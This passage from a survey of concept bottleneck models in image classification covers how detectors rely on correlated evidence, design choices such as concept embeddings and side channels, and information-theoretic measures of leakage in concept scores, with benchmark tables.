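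*ConceptSMILE* divided each of 40 retinal photographs into about seven segments and blacked out 50 different combinations of segments. It then measured the correlation between how strongly a mask affected a concept's region and how much the concept's score changed. The study tested MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that answered a fixed question about each concept. The table shows the range across four image collections.

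| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Neither model was better for every concept, so a single grade for each model would be misleading. The segments were too large to isolate a small lesion, though. Vessels run through most of the retina, so the high correlation for vessels with Qwen2.5-VL may partly reflect how much of the picture was black.

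The researchers also stamped a date on the photographs, which should not affect the explanations. Qwen2.5-VL's lesion explanations stayed almost identical, with an overlap of 0.98 to 1.00, although its lesion scores were only weakly related to the lesion areas. Stability is poor evidence of grounding, because a score that barely depends on the image will also be stable.

### Replacing one attribute

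The wing and beak example suggests testing the detector more directly, on a combination of attributes it has never seen. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) does this with generated pictures of familiar birds, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when asked for one with a yellow crown. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, so the researchers generated two pictures from the same noise, asking for a blue jay with a yellow crown in one and any bird with a yellow crown in the other. At each step, the method averaged the two noise estimates wherever they were similar, gradually phasing this out towards the end. The researchers kept only the blue jay picture.

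The dataset began with 500 generated pictures for each pairing of a species and a new attribute. For each pairing, a model that answers questions about images picked the 50 pictures that showed the attribute most clearly, and people checked samples and removed unreliable pairings. This left 38,400 pictures covering 33 species and 768 pairings.

The table shows how often each detector reported the new attribute, which was present, and how often it reported the original one, which was absent. The figures for new attributes cover only the 17 that are also among CUB's usual 112 concepts.

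| Detector | Concept accuracy on CUB | Reported the new attribute | Reported the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, detector and label predictor trained separately | 96.7% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Standard, trained together | 96.9% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Trained separately on labels for each photograph | 85.3% | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| A separate network for each concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 12.8% |
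| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model did worse than a coin toss at detecting the new attribute. That comparison is a little unfair, because a detector that usually predicts "absent" will do badly here even if it depends on the right part of the bird, and the separate networks hardly ever predicted "present". A more telling result is that both standard models with species-wide labels predicted the removed attribute more often than the new one. They seem to have identified the species and predicted its usual attributes. For one blue jay with a yellow crown, a model predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay.

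When Alshami and colleagues ran the test on six designs, all six reported the removed attribute more often than the new one. Their version of the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, reported the removed attribute 47.7% of the time and the new one 32.6% of the time. This model had seemed to be an exception, but its earlier success may have depended on details of training.

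CLIP and similar models have the same problem to a lesser degree, which matters when concept labels come from them. The models had to choose one attribute from a group, such as the crown colours, or "none". The best of the six models picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The models picked the removed attribute 18% to 27% of the time.

The unfamiliar style of generated pictures is unlikely to explain the whole gap between models and people, though it may confuse detectors. The researchers used only species that a bird classifier always recognised in generated pictures, and they kept the clearest examples of each attribute.

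### When does correlated evidence mislead?

Using correlated evidence is sometimes sensible. If a branch hides a bird's tail, a birdwatcher can still infer the tail's colour from the species. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how often number and colour matched in images of coloured digits. Concept accuracy, task accuracy and accuracy after interventions all rose as the share of matching images increased, since a model could predict the number from the colour.

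A detector that relies on a correlated feature does little harm if the user only wants an accurate list of concepts and the correlation still holds where the model is used. It is a problem for someone who wants to check the model's reasoning. If beak colour matches wing colour in 98% of birds, a "red wings" detector that depends on the beak will be 98% accurate but wrong about every bird in the other 2%, which are the birds for which a check is most valuable. The user will also inspect the wings to find the cause of an error that came from the beak.

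These errors can have more serious consequences in driving than in bird identification. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a model for dash-camera images that learned its concepts without labels. The concepts mostly responded to the background and not to red lights.

A model can also exaggerate a real correlation. Debole and colleagues give the example that bald people are more likely to have beards, so a detector could report a beard because the person has no hair. They use an impurity score that compares how well the learned concepts predict one another with how well the true concepts do. The score helps find mixed-up concepts, but Raman and colleagues found that it didn't distinguish detectors that were very sensitive to irrelevant pixels from less sensitive ones.

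### What has helped?

More varied training data seems to help. Raman and colleagues trained detectors on between a quarter and all of the concept combinations in each dataset. With half of the combinations, the largest score difference between images with the same concept value had fallen to 0.06 for the eight-shape pictures and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. But leaving out combinations also meant leaving out training images, so part of the improvement may come from having more images.

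They also recommend concept embedding models and a related design that represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. On the shape pictures, these reduced the effect of optimised changes from 1.000 to 0.724 and 0.635. But in the masking test, the concept embedding model was much worse than the standard model at telling the right shape from a wrong one. Covering the right shape moved its score by 0.380, and covering a wrong one moved it by 0.355. Penalising large weights and training on optimised changes didn't bring the effect of such changes below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

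A more direct remedy is to include the location of each concept in the training data. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) introduces a bottleneck model trained with outlines of the relevant regions. Training encourages positive evidence for a concept inside its outline and suppresses it outside. The finished model needs only the image, but supplying the outlines for training adds to the labelling work. Outlines also can't teach a detector to separate two properties of the same region, such as a wing's colour and its pattern. For that, the training images need to show the two properties in different combinations.

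## How do model architecture and training affect the explanation?

Better labels and more varied images help a detector respond to the right evidence, but the model's design also affects the explanation. Two models trained on the same photographs and concepts can differ greatly in how much of each prediction their explanations account for.

### Training the detector and the label predictor

Koh and colleagues compared three training orders. In independent training, the detector g learns to match the concept labels c, and the label predictor f learns to predict the answer y from those same labels. The two parts first work together when the model is in use. In sequential training, the detector learns first, and f then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

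L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y is the error in the answer, L_C is the error in one concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ at zero the concept labels have no influence, and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

| Training | Wrong species (CUB) | Wrong concepts (CUB) | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|---|
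| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The arthritis figures are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

The training order also changes what a weight means. After independent training, a weight describes how a true concept relates to the answer, while after sequential training it also reflects how well the detector works. For example, if the detector often misses striped chests, a sequentially trained f may give stripes a small weight even though they identify the species. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* still favours sequential training as a compromise, because f learns from the kind of scores it will receive in use.

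Joint training can change the concept scores. For the birds, Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so each concept's error counted a hundredth as much as the species error, though the 112 concepts together counted about as much. On the X-rays, the scores matched the true concepts less well with λ at 0.01 than at 1. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports a more extreme test with only one concept in the bottleneck, where the jointly trained model seemed to learn more about the answer than the concept's true value could provide, a case of leakage. The other two training orders don't reward the detector for this.

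Concept labels can also improve a model without explaining its predictions. Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict both the concepts and the species, with neither prediction depending on the other. It got the species wrong 16.2% of the time, the lowest error rate in the table. But the predicted concepts don't explain the predicted species, since changing a concept would not change the species prediction.

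### The form of a concept

A hard bottleneck passes the label predictor only a yes or no for each concept. The list of concepts is therefore a complete account of what the predictor receives, and two photographs with the same list always get the same answer. But rounding blocks the training signal, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Developers can train the parts separately or use a smooth approximation of the rounding step. Soft scores avoid this problem, but the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 can carry information unrelated to the concept.

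Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues gave each concept more room in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022). Their model computes two vectors per concept from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

Suppose that for "white wings" in one photograph, p is 0.9, c⁺ is (2, 1) and c⁻ is (0, −1). The mixture is (1.8, 0.8), and a linear label predictor with weights 0.5 and 1 turns it into a contribution of 1.7. Another photograph may have the same p and c⁻ but a c⁺ of (1, 3), which makes the contribution 3.05. A reader would see "white wings: 90%" for both photographs and could not tell that the contributions differ.

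The vectors seem to hold more information than the concept itself. The nearest neighbours of a photograph, measured by its "white wings" vector, tended to be photographs of the same species. A probabilistic concept bottleneck model replaces each vector with a normal distribution over vectors. According to *ReCBM* (2026), this lets an explanation include the uncertainty of each concept as well as its predicted value.

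These designs predict each concept separately, although a bird whose main colour is yellow probably has a yellow crown too. An autoregressive bottleneck predicts the concepts in a fixed order, and each prediction can draw on the ones before it. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues developed a faster alternative in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). Their network predicts an average score for every concept, before conversion to a probability, and a table of covariances that describes how the scores vary together. If a user fixes the score of concept a at η, the expected score of concept b becomes

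μ_b + (Σ_ab / Σ_aa)(η − μ_a),

where μ is an average, Σ_ab is the covariance of the two scores and Σ_aa is the variance of a's score. With a covariance of 1.5 and a variance of 2, raising "mainly yellow" by 2 raises "yellow crown" by 1.5. If the crown's score was −0.5, its probability goes from about 38% to 73%.

The covariances also show readers which concepts the model treats as related. One version of the model learns a single table for the whole dataset, which people can inspect as a map. A more flexible version computes a new table for each image, and its probabilities were better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, they differed from the actual frequencies by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for a plain hard bottleneck and 7.1 for a concept embedding model. The tables grow quickly, from 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts to almost 400,000 for 892. The autoregressive model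 avoids this table but took 15 times as long as the others to process the test images.

*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) replaces the one-way path from concepts to answer with a network that assigns an energy to each combination of image, concepts and answer. Combinations that fit together get low energy, and the model searches for the concepts and answer with the lowest energy. It can also compute conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a black wing given the species.

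On CUB, the form of the concepts made little difference to accuracy. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that task accuracy ranged from 67.7% for the hard bottleneck to 69.9% for the flexible stochastic one, with concept accuracy close to 95% throughout.

### Side channels

A side channel compensates for an incomplete concept list by passing on extra, unnamed image features. The simplest version adds unnamed neurons to the concept layer. Hybrid post hoc models instead add a correction computed from the backbone's features to the concept-based score. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that post hoc models typically need such a connection to be competitively accurate. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an incremental version that tries to match the extra directions to nameable concepts afterwards.

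The unnamed features may also duplicate a named concept, as Koh and colleagues warned. An explanation might then show only a small contribution from stripes because most of their effect passes through the unnamed features.

Debot and Marra measured how much models depend on this extra information in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025). They replace the side channel's output with something that doesn't depend on the image, and count how many predictions stay the same. A score of 100% means that removing the side channel never changes the answer. (They give a margin of two percentage points for a test on 1,000 images, but their own formula gives about four.)

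Several published designs scored low when trained only for accuracy. Some relied on the side channel even when adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts are the digits and fully determine the sum. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is removed. In a linear model that judged whether celebrities look young, the penalty lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 84.8%. The model's largest weights, many of which had belonged to unnamed neurons, now belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

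*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes randomly switching off the whole side channel during training, so that the model learns to use concepts where it can. In Debot and Marra's comparison, their penalty reduced dependence on the side channel more than this method did.

Researchers disagree about whether concept embeddings count as a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all information passes through the concepts, since the concept labels help train every vector. Debot and Marra treat the vectors as a side channel because nothing ties their individual entries to a human meaning. The "white wings" example supports Debot and Marra's view, since the answer could change while every reported probability stayed the same.

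### The label predictor

A sparse linear label predictor gives a short explanation that readers can check by addition. It can express some strict rules, such as the Sudoku rule that all 27 concepts must hold, but not all of them. For example, if a bird belongs to species A when it has exactly one of two markings, no weighted sum of the two markings can separate species A from the rest, even if the detector makes no mistakes.

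Debot and Marra point out that a linear model with a side channel can get around this by storing "first marking but not the second" in an unnamed neuron, so the model may need its side channel even when the concepts are complete. A deeper label predictor can learn the rule from the concepts alone, but a reader can no longer see how it combines them. The extra depth isn't always necessary. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues got similar accuracy from a linear label predictor and a three-layer one, though the deeper one benefited more from corrected concepts.

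Rules are another way to express such combinations. The deep concept reasoner generates a new rule for each image, specifying which concepts matter and whether each should be present or absent. The concept memory reasoner learns a fixed set of rules and selects one for each image. The rule is readable, but a neural network with access to the image generates or selects it. If that network has already recognised the bird, it can select whichever rule gives the right answer, and the explanation won't show why.

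In the typed decision models that Skirzyński and colleagues describe, a language model answers fixed questions, which act as the concepts. A rule that a developer wrote then turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action.

| Design | What determines the answer | Advantage for the explanation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | Yes or no for each concept | The same concepts always give the same answer | Low accuracy if the concepts are incomplete |
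| Soft bottleneck | One score per concept | Shows degrees of confidence | Scores can carry extra information |
| Concept embedding | One vector per concept | Concept probabilities alongside high accuracy | Equal probabilities can have different effects |
| Probabilistic | A distribution over vectors for each concept | Shows uncertainty | Doesn't model links between concepts |
| Autoregressive | Yes or no, predicted in order | Takes related concepts into account | Slow predictions |
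| Stochastic | Yes or no, predicted together | Shows which concepts are related | Large covariance tables |
| Energy-based | The best-fitting combination of concepts and answer | Gives probabilities linking concepts and classes | Needs a search for each prediction |
| Side channel | Concepts and unnamed features | Keeps named concepts when the list is incomplete | Part of the answer stays unexplained |
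| Learned rules | Concepts and a rule chosen for the image | The rule is readable | The choice of rule is not |

### Layers, pooling and backbones

The layer from which a method reads concepts determines which part of the computation is left unexplained. Concepts from layers near the output, such as "wheel", leave little computation between the concept and the answer, but they don't show how the network recognised a wheel. Concepts from early layers, such as "yellow", are closer to the pixels but leave more of the later computation unexplained.

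Many methods use features taken after pooling, which removes much of the spatial detail. A ResNet50 usually ends with a 7 by 7 grid of positions, each with its own activations, and pooling averages each feature over the 49 positions. A beak that produces an activation of 9.8 at one position and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.2, the same as a faint activation of 0.2 across the whole picture. After pooling, a method can't distinguish these two cases using that feature.

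Vision transformers split an image into patches and let information pass between them. They often collect this information in one extra vector, the class token, which has no position in the image. Several designs with discovered concepts highlighted inconsistent things, especially in datasets with small parts, and Alshami and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the designs read such summaries. One of the two exceptions reads features before pooling. They attribute the other's success to a different kind of sparse autoencoder, so these results don't isolate the effect of pooling.

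ICE and CRAFT are also harder to apply to transformers, because they factorise activations into non-negative parts. This suits many convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, because they set negative activations to zero. The activations passed between a transformer's layers can be positive or negative. No sum of non-negative parts can produce (4, −2), and replacing negative values with zero would make (4, −2) and (4, −5) identical. A sparse autoencoder can represent negative activations because its feature directions can have negative entries, even though the amount of each feature is non-negative.

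A more capable vision model doesn't necessarily have features that are easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision transformers by testing people on where a feature was active and what it represented, collecting more than 15,000 responses. Foundation models, which learn from broad collections of data, were consistently harder to interpret than models of the same size trained on labelled classes. Interpretability was unrelated to task performance on every benchmark examined. It was higher for features active in a small area and for models whose representation of broad similarities matched people's. One of the foundation models, DINOv3, was trained to keep its features local, which suggests that a capable model can also be interpretable.

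Researchers have studied the effect of model size mostly through heatmaps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) covers nine convolutional networks, from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-201, and two transformers. Larger models didn't consistently produce heatmaps that located the relevant region better. This result provides little evidence about whether the models' concepts are sound, and two transformers are too few to establish how transformers compare with convolutional networks.

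### Making every contribution traceable

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues changed the backbone itself in *FaCT* (2025). They use B-cos layers, in which each neuron computes

(w · x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

where w is a weight vector of length 1 and B controls how strongly the neuron favours inputs that point along w. With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the product w · x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The neuron has in effect applied the weights (0.6, 0) to this input. Since every layer works this way and adds no constants, the layers multiply out to a single set of weights for each image.

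In one method, a sparse autoencoder sits between two layers, and the rest of the network uses only its reconstruction. The class score is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one image of a school bus, the concept "yellow" supplied 4.3% of the score. All classes share the same concepts. When a model mistook basketball for volleyball, the explanation showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both scores.

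This design lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points compared with the original B-cos networks, and it worked on both convolutional networks and transformers. The discovered concepts were also more consistent than single channels of the B-cos network, scoring 0.37 compared with 0.09. The score is based on how similar the image regions behind each concept are, measured with features from another network, minus the same measure for random regions.

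We can't tell from an exact sum what would happen without a concept, because removing one changes the weights applied to the others. So the researchers also deleted concepts in order of their contributions. The class score and overall accuracy fell faster than when the researchers ordered deletions by earlier measures of importance. At one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions, because a small group of concepts contributed to every decision. The advantage over earlier measures remained when the researchers did not delete this group.

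In the user study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable each concept was on a five-point scale, based on the ten images that activated it most. They found the discovered concepts much clearer than the network's channels. They rated early-layer concepts about half a point higher when shown maps of the contributing pixels. However, this comparison covers only concepts rated 2.5 or lower without the maps, and such concepts would tend to get higher ratings the second time anyway. The volunteers also judged only whether a concept seemed meaningful. Naming the concepts remains a separate problem, as an automatic labelling method called the one for limbs "flexible".

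### Must interpretability cost accuracy?

Early attribute-based models performed worse than their competitors, which gave concepts a reputation for reducing accuracy. Koh and colleagues, however, saw no overall trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy. Their X-ray results support this, but the concepts in that task are the same clinical signs doctors use to assign the arthritis grade. The bird results support it less well, since even the jointly trained model was less accurate than the ordinary network.

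A bottleneck can also improve accuracy when test conditions differ from training conditions. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the bottleneck models did so in 48.2% to 49.6%. In the training images, species that shared a concept had different backgrounds, so the background predicted the concept less well than it predicted the species.

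Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues agreed that earlier bottlenecks sacrificed accuracy, and presented embeddings as a way to avoid the trade-off. In one test on CelebA, their model had only six concepts for 256 classes, yet it was about five percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts. Six yes-or-no values have only 64 combinations, too few to separate 256 classes, so the embeddings must have supplied the rest of the information.

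Their claim also depends on how they measured interpretability. They grouped images with similar vectors for a concept and checked whether the images in each group had the same label for that concept. The vectors can carry extra information without lowering this score. On CUB, every bird of a species has the same labels, so vectors that only identified the species would score very well.

Alshami and colleagues compared the designs on the same ResNet50 backbone. The hard designs in the table are one autoregressive and two stochastic models. The soft designs are a standard bottleneck, a concept embedding model and a minimal bottleneck, which is meant to limit extra information.

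| Dataset | Ordinary network | Hard designs | Soft designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73% | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 9–10% | 71–75% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 52–70% | 80–83% |

On CUB, the concepts nearly determine the species, and the hard designs lose almost no accuracy. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts, all of them parts, for 158 classes. A predictor given the true concept values reached about 12% accuracy, so the hard designs were close to the limit of what these concepts allow. The soft designs reached 71–75%, which must come mostly from information that the part names don't describe.

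## What happens when concept scores carry more than the concepts?

Concept accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls, so a score can count as correct and still carry other information. Suppose a dataset holds equal numbers of zebras and tigers, and the only concept is "striped". A detector outputs 0.9 for every zebra and 0.8 for every tiger. Its concept accuracy is 100%, because all the animals are striped and both scores are above 0.5. But a label predictor can compute 20 × score − 17, which is 1 for zebras and −1 for tigers, and classify every animal correctly. According to the explanation, the model recognised a zebra by its stripes, which can't be true because tigers have them too.

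Concept scores can carry information about the answer beyond the true concept values, which researchers call leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A model recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. Training may then store clues about the spread in the score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that score will also change those clues without knowing it.

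### Measuring leakage in bits

Information theory offers a way to put a number on this. The entropy of the answer y measures how uncertain it is before we see anything:

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and 200 equally common species have 7.6 bits. The mutual information I(a; y) = H(y) − H(y | a) is how much learning a reduces the uncertainty about y, on average.

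Parisini and colleagues compare how much the predicted concept ĉ and the true concept c tell us about the answer. Their measure, concepts-task leakage (CTL), is

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y)).

In the example, the true concept is "striped" for every animal, so I(c; y) is 0. The score identifies the class, so I(ĉ; y) is 1 bit. H(y) is also 1 bit, which makes the leakage 1, the highest possible value. If we round both scores to "yes", the leakage drops to 0. The label predictor can then only guess, so its accuracy drops to 50%. For a model with many concepts, the researchers average the leakage over all of them.

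Scores can also carry extra information about one another. Suppose wing colour and beak colour are unrelated in real birds, but the scores for "black wings" and "black beak" rise and fall together. The researchers measure this leakage between concepts as

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Extra information in concept scores can improve a model's accuracy, because a well-predicted concept can make up for a badly predicted one. Like the impurity score that Debole and colleagues used, it allows for concepts that really are related.

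Ordinary accuracy can miss both kinds of leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on computer-generated shapes, giving the concept labels one-tenth as much weight in one as in the other. Both models got every concept and every answer right, but the one with less weight on the concepts leaked far more. When given the true concept values, its label predictor was 67 percentage points less accurate than a predictor trained on those values. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this kind of accuracy loss and CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for the older impurity score. The impurity score was also well above zero for hard models, and it varied between evaluations because each one requires training new networks.

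Leakage was higher when training gave the concepts little weight, and when the scores were unbounded numbers instead of probabilities. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear label predictor when the true rule wasn't linear increased it in 7 of 9. For example, when a species is defined by having exactly one of two markings, the detector can compensate for the linear predictor's limits by making the score for one marking depend on both. Giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage in ordinary soft models but never removed it, and leakage sometimes rose again at very high weights.

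### Why the estimates are uncertain

A graded score can take so many values that we can't count how often each one occurs with each class. Parisini and colleagues estimate the mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points. This is reasonable for single scores, but the estimate's error depends on the number of dimensions, so they can't fairly compare a concept embedding model's 16-number vectors with a yes-or-no value.

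Among the embedding models compared, those whose vectors carried more information about the answer had higher task accuracy, but those with higher concept accuracy did not. Training with more weight on the concepts reduced leakage in the probabilities that users see, but the vectors behind those probabilities then carried more information about other concepts. A leakage test on the probabilities alone would miss this increase.

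CTL's formula can also miss leakage, even with perfect estimates. Take 200 equally common bird species, 20 of which have red wings, and a hard detector that misses the red wings of just one species. The detector is 99.5% accurate, and its consistent mistake separates that species from the other 19. But the detector's output, which is "yes" for 19 species, carries slightly less information about the species than the true label, which is "yes" for 20, so CTL is 0. The example also shows that rounding alone doesn't guarantee that a model won't leak. Parisini and colleagues say that hard models can't leak by definition, but they mean models whose two parts learn separately.

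Two scores can also reveal the class together even when neither does alone. Suppose the scores for "striped" and "four-legged" are each 0.8 or 0.9 at random, but they always match for zebras and never match for tigers. CTL is 0 because neither score alone helps predict the class, but checking whether the two scores match is enough to tell zebras from tigers every time.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that covers both cases. It takes all the concepts at once and asks what the scores add for someone who already knows the true values:

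I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores. The estimate is the first classifier's average error minus the second's. It will be too high if the first classifier is poor and too low if the second is.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much information leaked. The estimates mostly fell when the real leakage fell, but how steadily they fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most dependable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, which are impossible for a quantity of information. The researchers attribute these to noise and the limits of the estimator. That is probably right, but it means a small positive estimate is only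 weak evidence of leakage. They haven't tested the measure on real images. They also cite earlier work that found leakage in hard concepts, though less than in soft ones.

### A penalty on surplus information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Training rewards a score for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so limiting the number of scores doesn't limit the information in each one. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the objective, as long as the concept could be read from it.

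Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the missing penalty. For yes-or-no concepts it amounts to

γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the raw score before its conversion to a probability, tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each raw score.

The zebra and tiger scores of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to raw scores of about 2.2 and 1.4. Both animals are striped, so each has a target of 3. The squared distances from the target are 0.6 and 2.6, and the penalty pulls both scores towards 3, where they no longer distinguish the animals. The noise also makes the animals harder to distinguish. With a gap of only 0.8 between the raw scores, a predictor using the noisy values would be right about 66% of the time. The model could overcome the noise by moving the scores further apart, but the penalty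 discourages that.

To test the method, the researchers left some known properties out of the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these properties the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts explained. Each cell in the table gives this share, followed by the task accuracy. MPI3D and Shapes3D are image collections with known factors such as colour and size, and the task in both is to name an object's shape.

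| Dataset | Standard bottleneck | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 2.4% / 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.9% / 90.1% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

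On the two artificial tasks, the strong penalty removed the extra information and most of the accuracy with it. Almudévar and colleagues say this shouldn't count against the method, since the lost accuracy came from information that the concepts don't contain. By this reasoning, the standard model's perfect score on Shapes3D depended on that extra information. This diagnosis is fair, but few people would want to use the resulting model.

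With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the scores carried only 2.5% of the left-out information, yet accuracy was still 100%, compared with 30% for the strictest model. The left-out properties were the colours of the floor and wall. Presumably the scores had stopped carrying these colours but still carried the object's shape, which is the answer itself and which this measure doesn't cover. A model can therefore show low leakage by this measure and still depend on leakage for most of its accuracy.

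The penalty had little effect on CIFAR-10. Concept predictions on that dataset were only about 85% accurate, and a detector's uncertainty and errors also carry information about the image. Almudévar and colleagues say that removing all the extra information is difficult on varied images and may require a stronger backbone.

In Shapes3D, some of the extra information was about orientation, which doesn't help to identify the shape. The standard model's scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation. A concept embedding model's vectors removed 41%, nearly as much as an ordinary network's activations. The minimal model removed none, at any strength of the penalty.

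### What CBM-Bench found

Alshami and colleagues built CBM-Bench to measure leakage and other properties that accuracy doesn't show. For models trained on concept labels, they tested the three hard and three soft designs from their accuracy comparison, training each three times per dataset. They used all of CUB and PartImageNet, and a subset of 4,737 Pascal-Part images that each contain a single labelled object.

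They measure leakage with CTL. To this they add purity, which is high when each true concept matches one score much better than any other. The distance between a true concept and a score is

VI = H(c | ĉ) + H(ĉ | c),

the uncertainty that remains about each when we know the other. The agreement between them is 1/(1 + VI), and the purity of a concept is its best agreement minus its second best. If "striped" has an agreement of 1 with its own score and 0.4 with the score for "four-legged", its purity is 0.6.

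To measure output completeness, they remove concepts from the model one at a time, starting with the most influential, and plot the remaining accuracy. A small area under the curve means accuracy falls quickly, so the model depends on few concepts. They also run the test in reverse, starting with no concepts and restoring them. Elsewhere, "completeness" refers to whether the true concepts are enough to determine the answer, which is a separate question. To measure localisation, they use the energy pointing game and the altered birds of Bader and colleagues.

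| | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts / classes | 112 / 200 | 40 / 158 | 89 / 20 |
| Concept accuracy | 72–96% | 98–99% | 77–97% |
| Leakage, hard models | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Leakage, soft models | present | higher | higher |
| Localisation (Grad-CAM) | 0.26–0.40 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Area under removal curve: hard models | 0.07–0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11–0.19 |
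| Standard bottleneck | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Minimal bottleneck | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Leakage is clearest on PartImageNet, where the true concepts allow only about 12% task accuracy but the soft models reach 71 to 75%. Its concepts are parts such as "quadruped head" and "quadruped tail", which can show that an animal has four legs but not which animal it is. Around 60 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy must therefore come from something other than the presence or absence of these parts.

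The minimal bottleneck was one of these soft models, at 72%, so the penalty at the strength used here left plenty of extra information. Its concept accuracy on CUB was also only 72%, compared with about 96% in Almudévar and colleagues' own experiments, so the settings evidently matter a great deal.

Hard models had higher purity on all three datasets, and every model had lower purity on the two datasets of parts. The purity formula may explain some of that drop. Two unrelated concepts that each appear in half the images have an agreement of 0.33, so perfect detectors would have a purity of 0.67. If each appears in 2% of the images, their agreement is 0.78, because both are nearly always absent, and perfect detectors would have a purity of 0.22. Many parts in PartImageNet are that rare, so purity is more useful for comparing models on one dataset than for comparing datasets.

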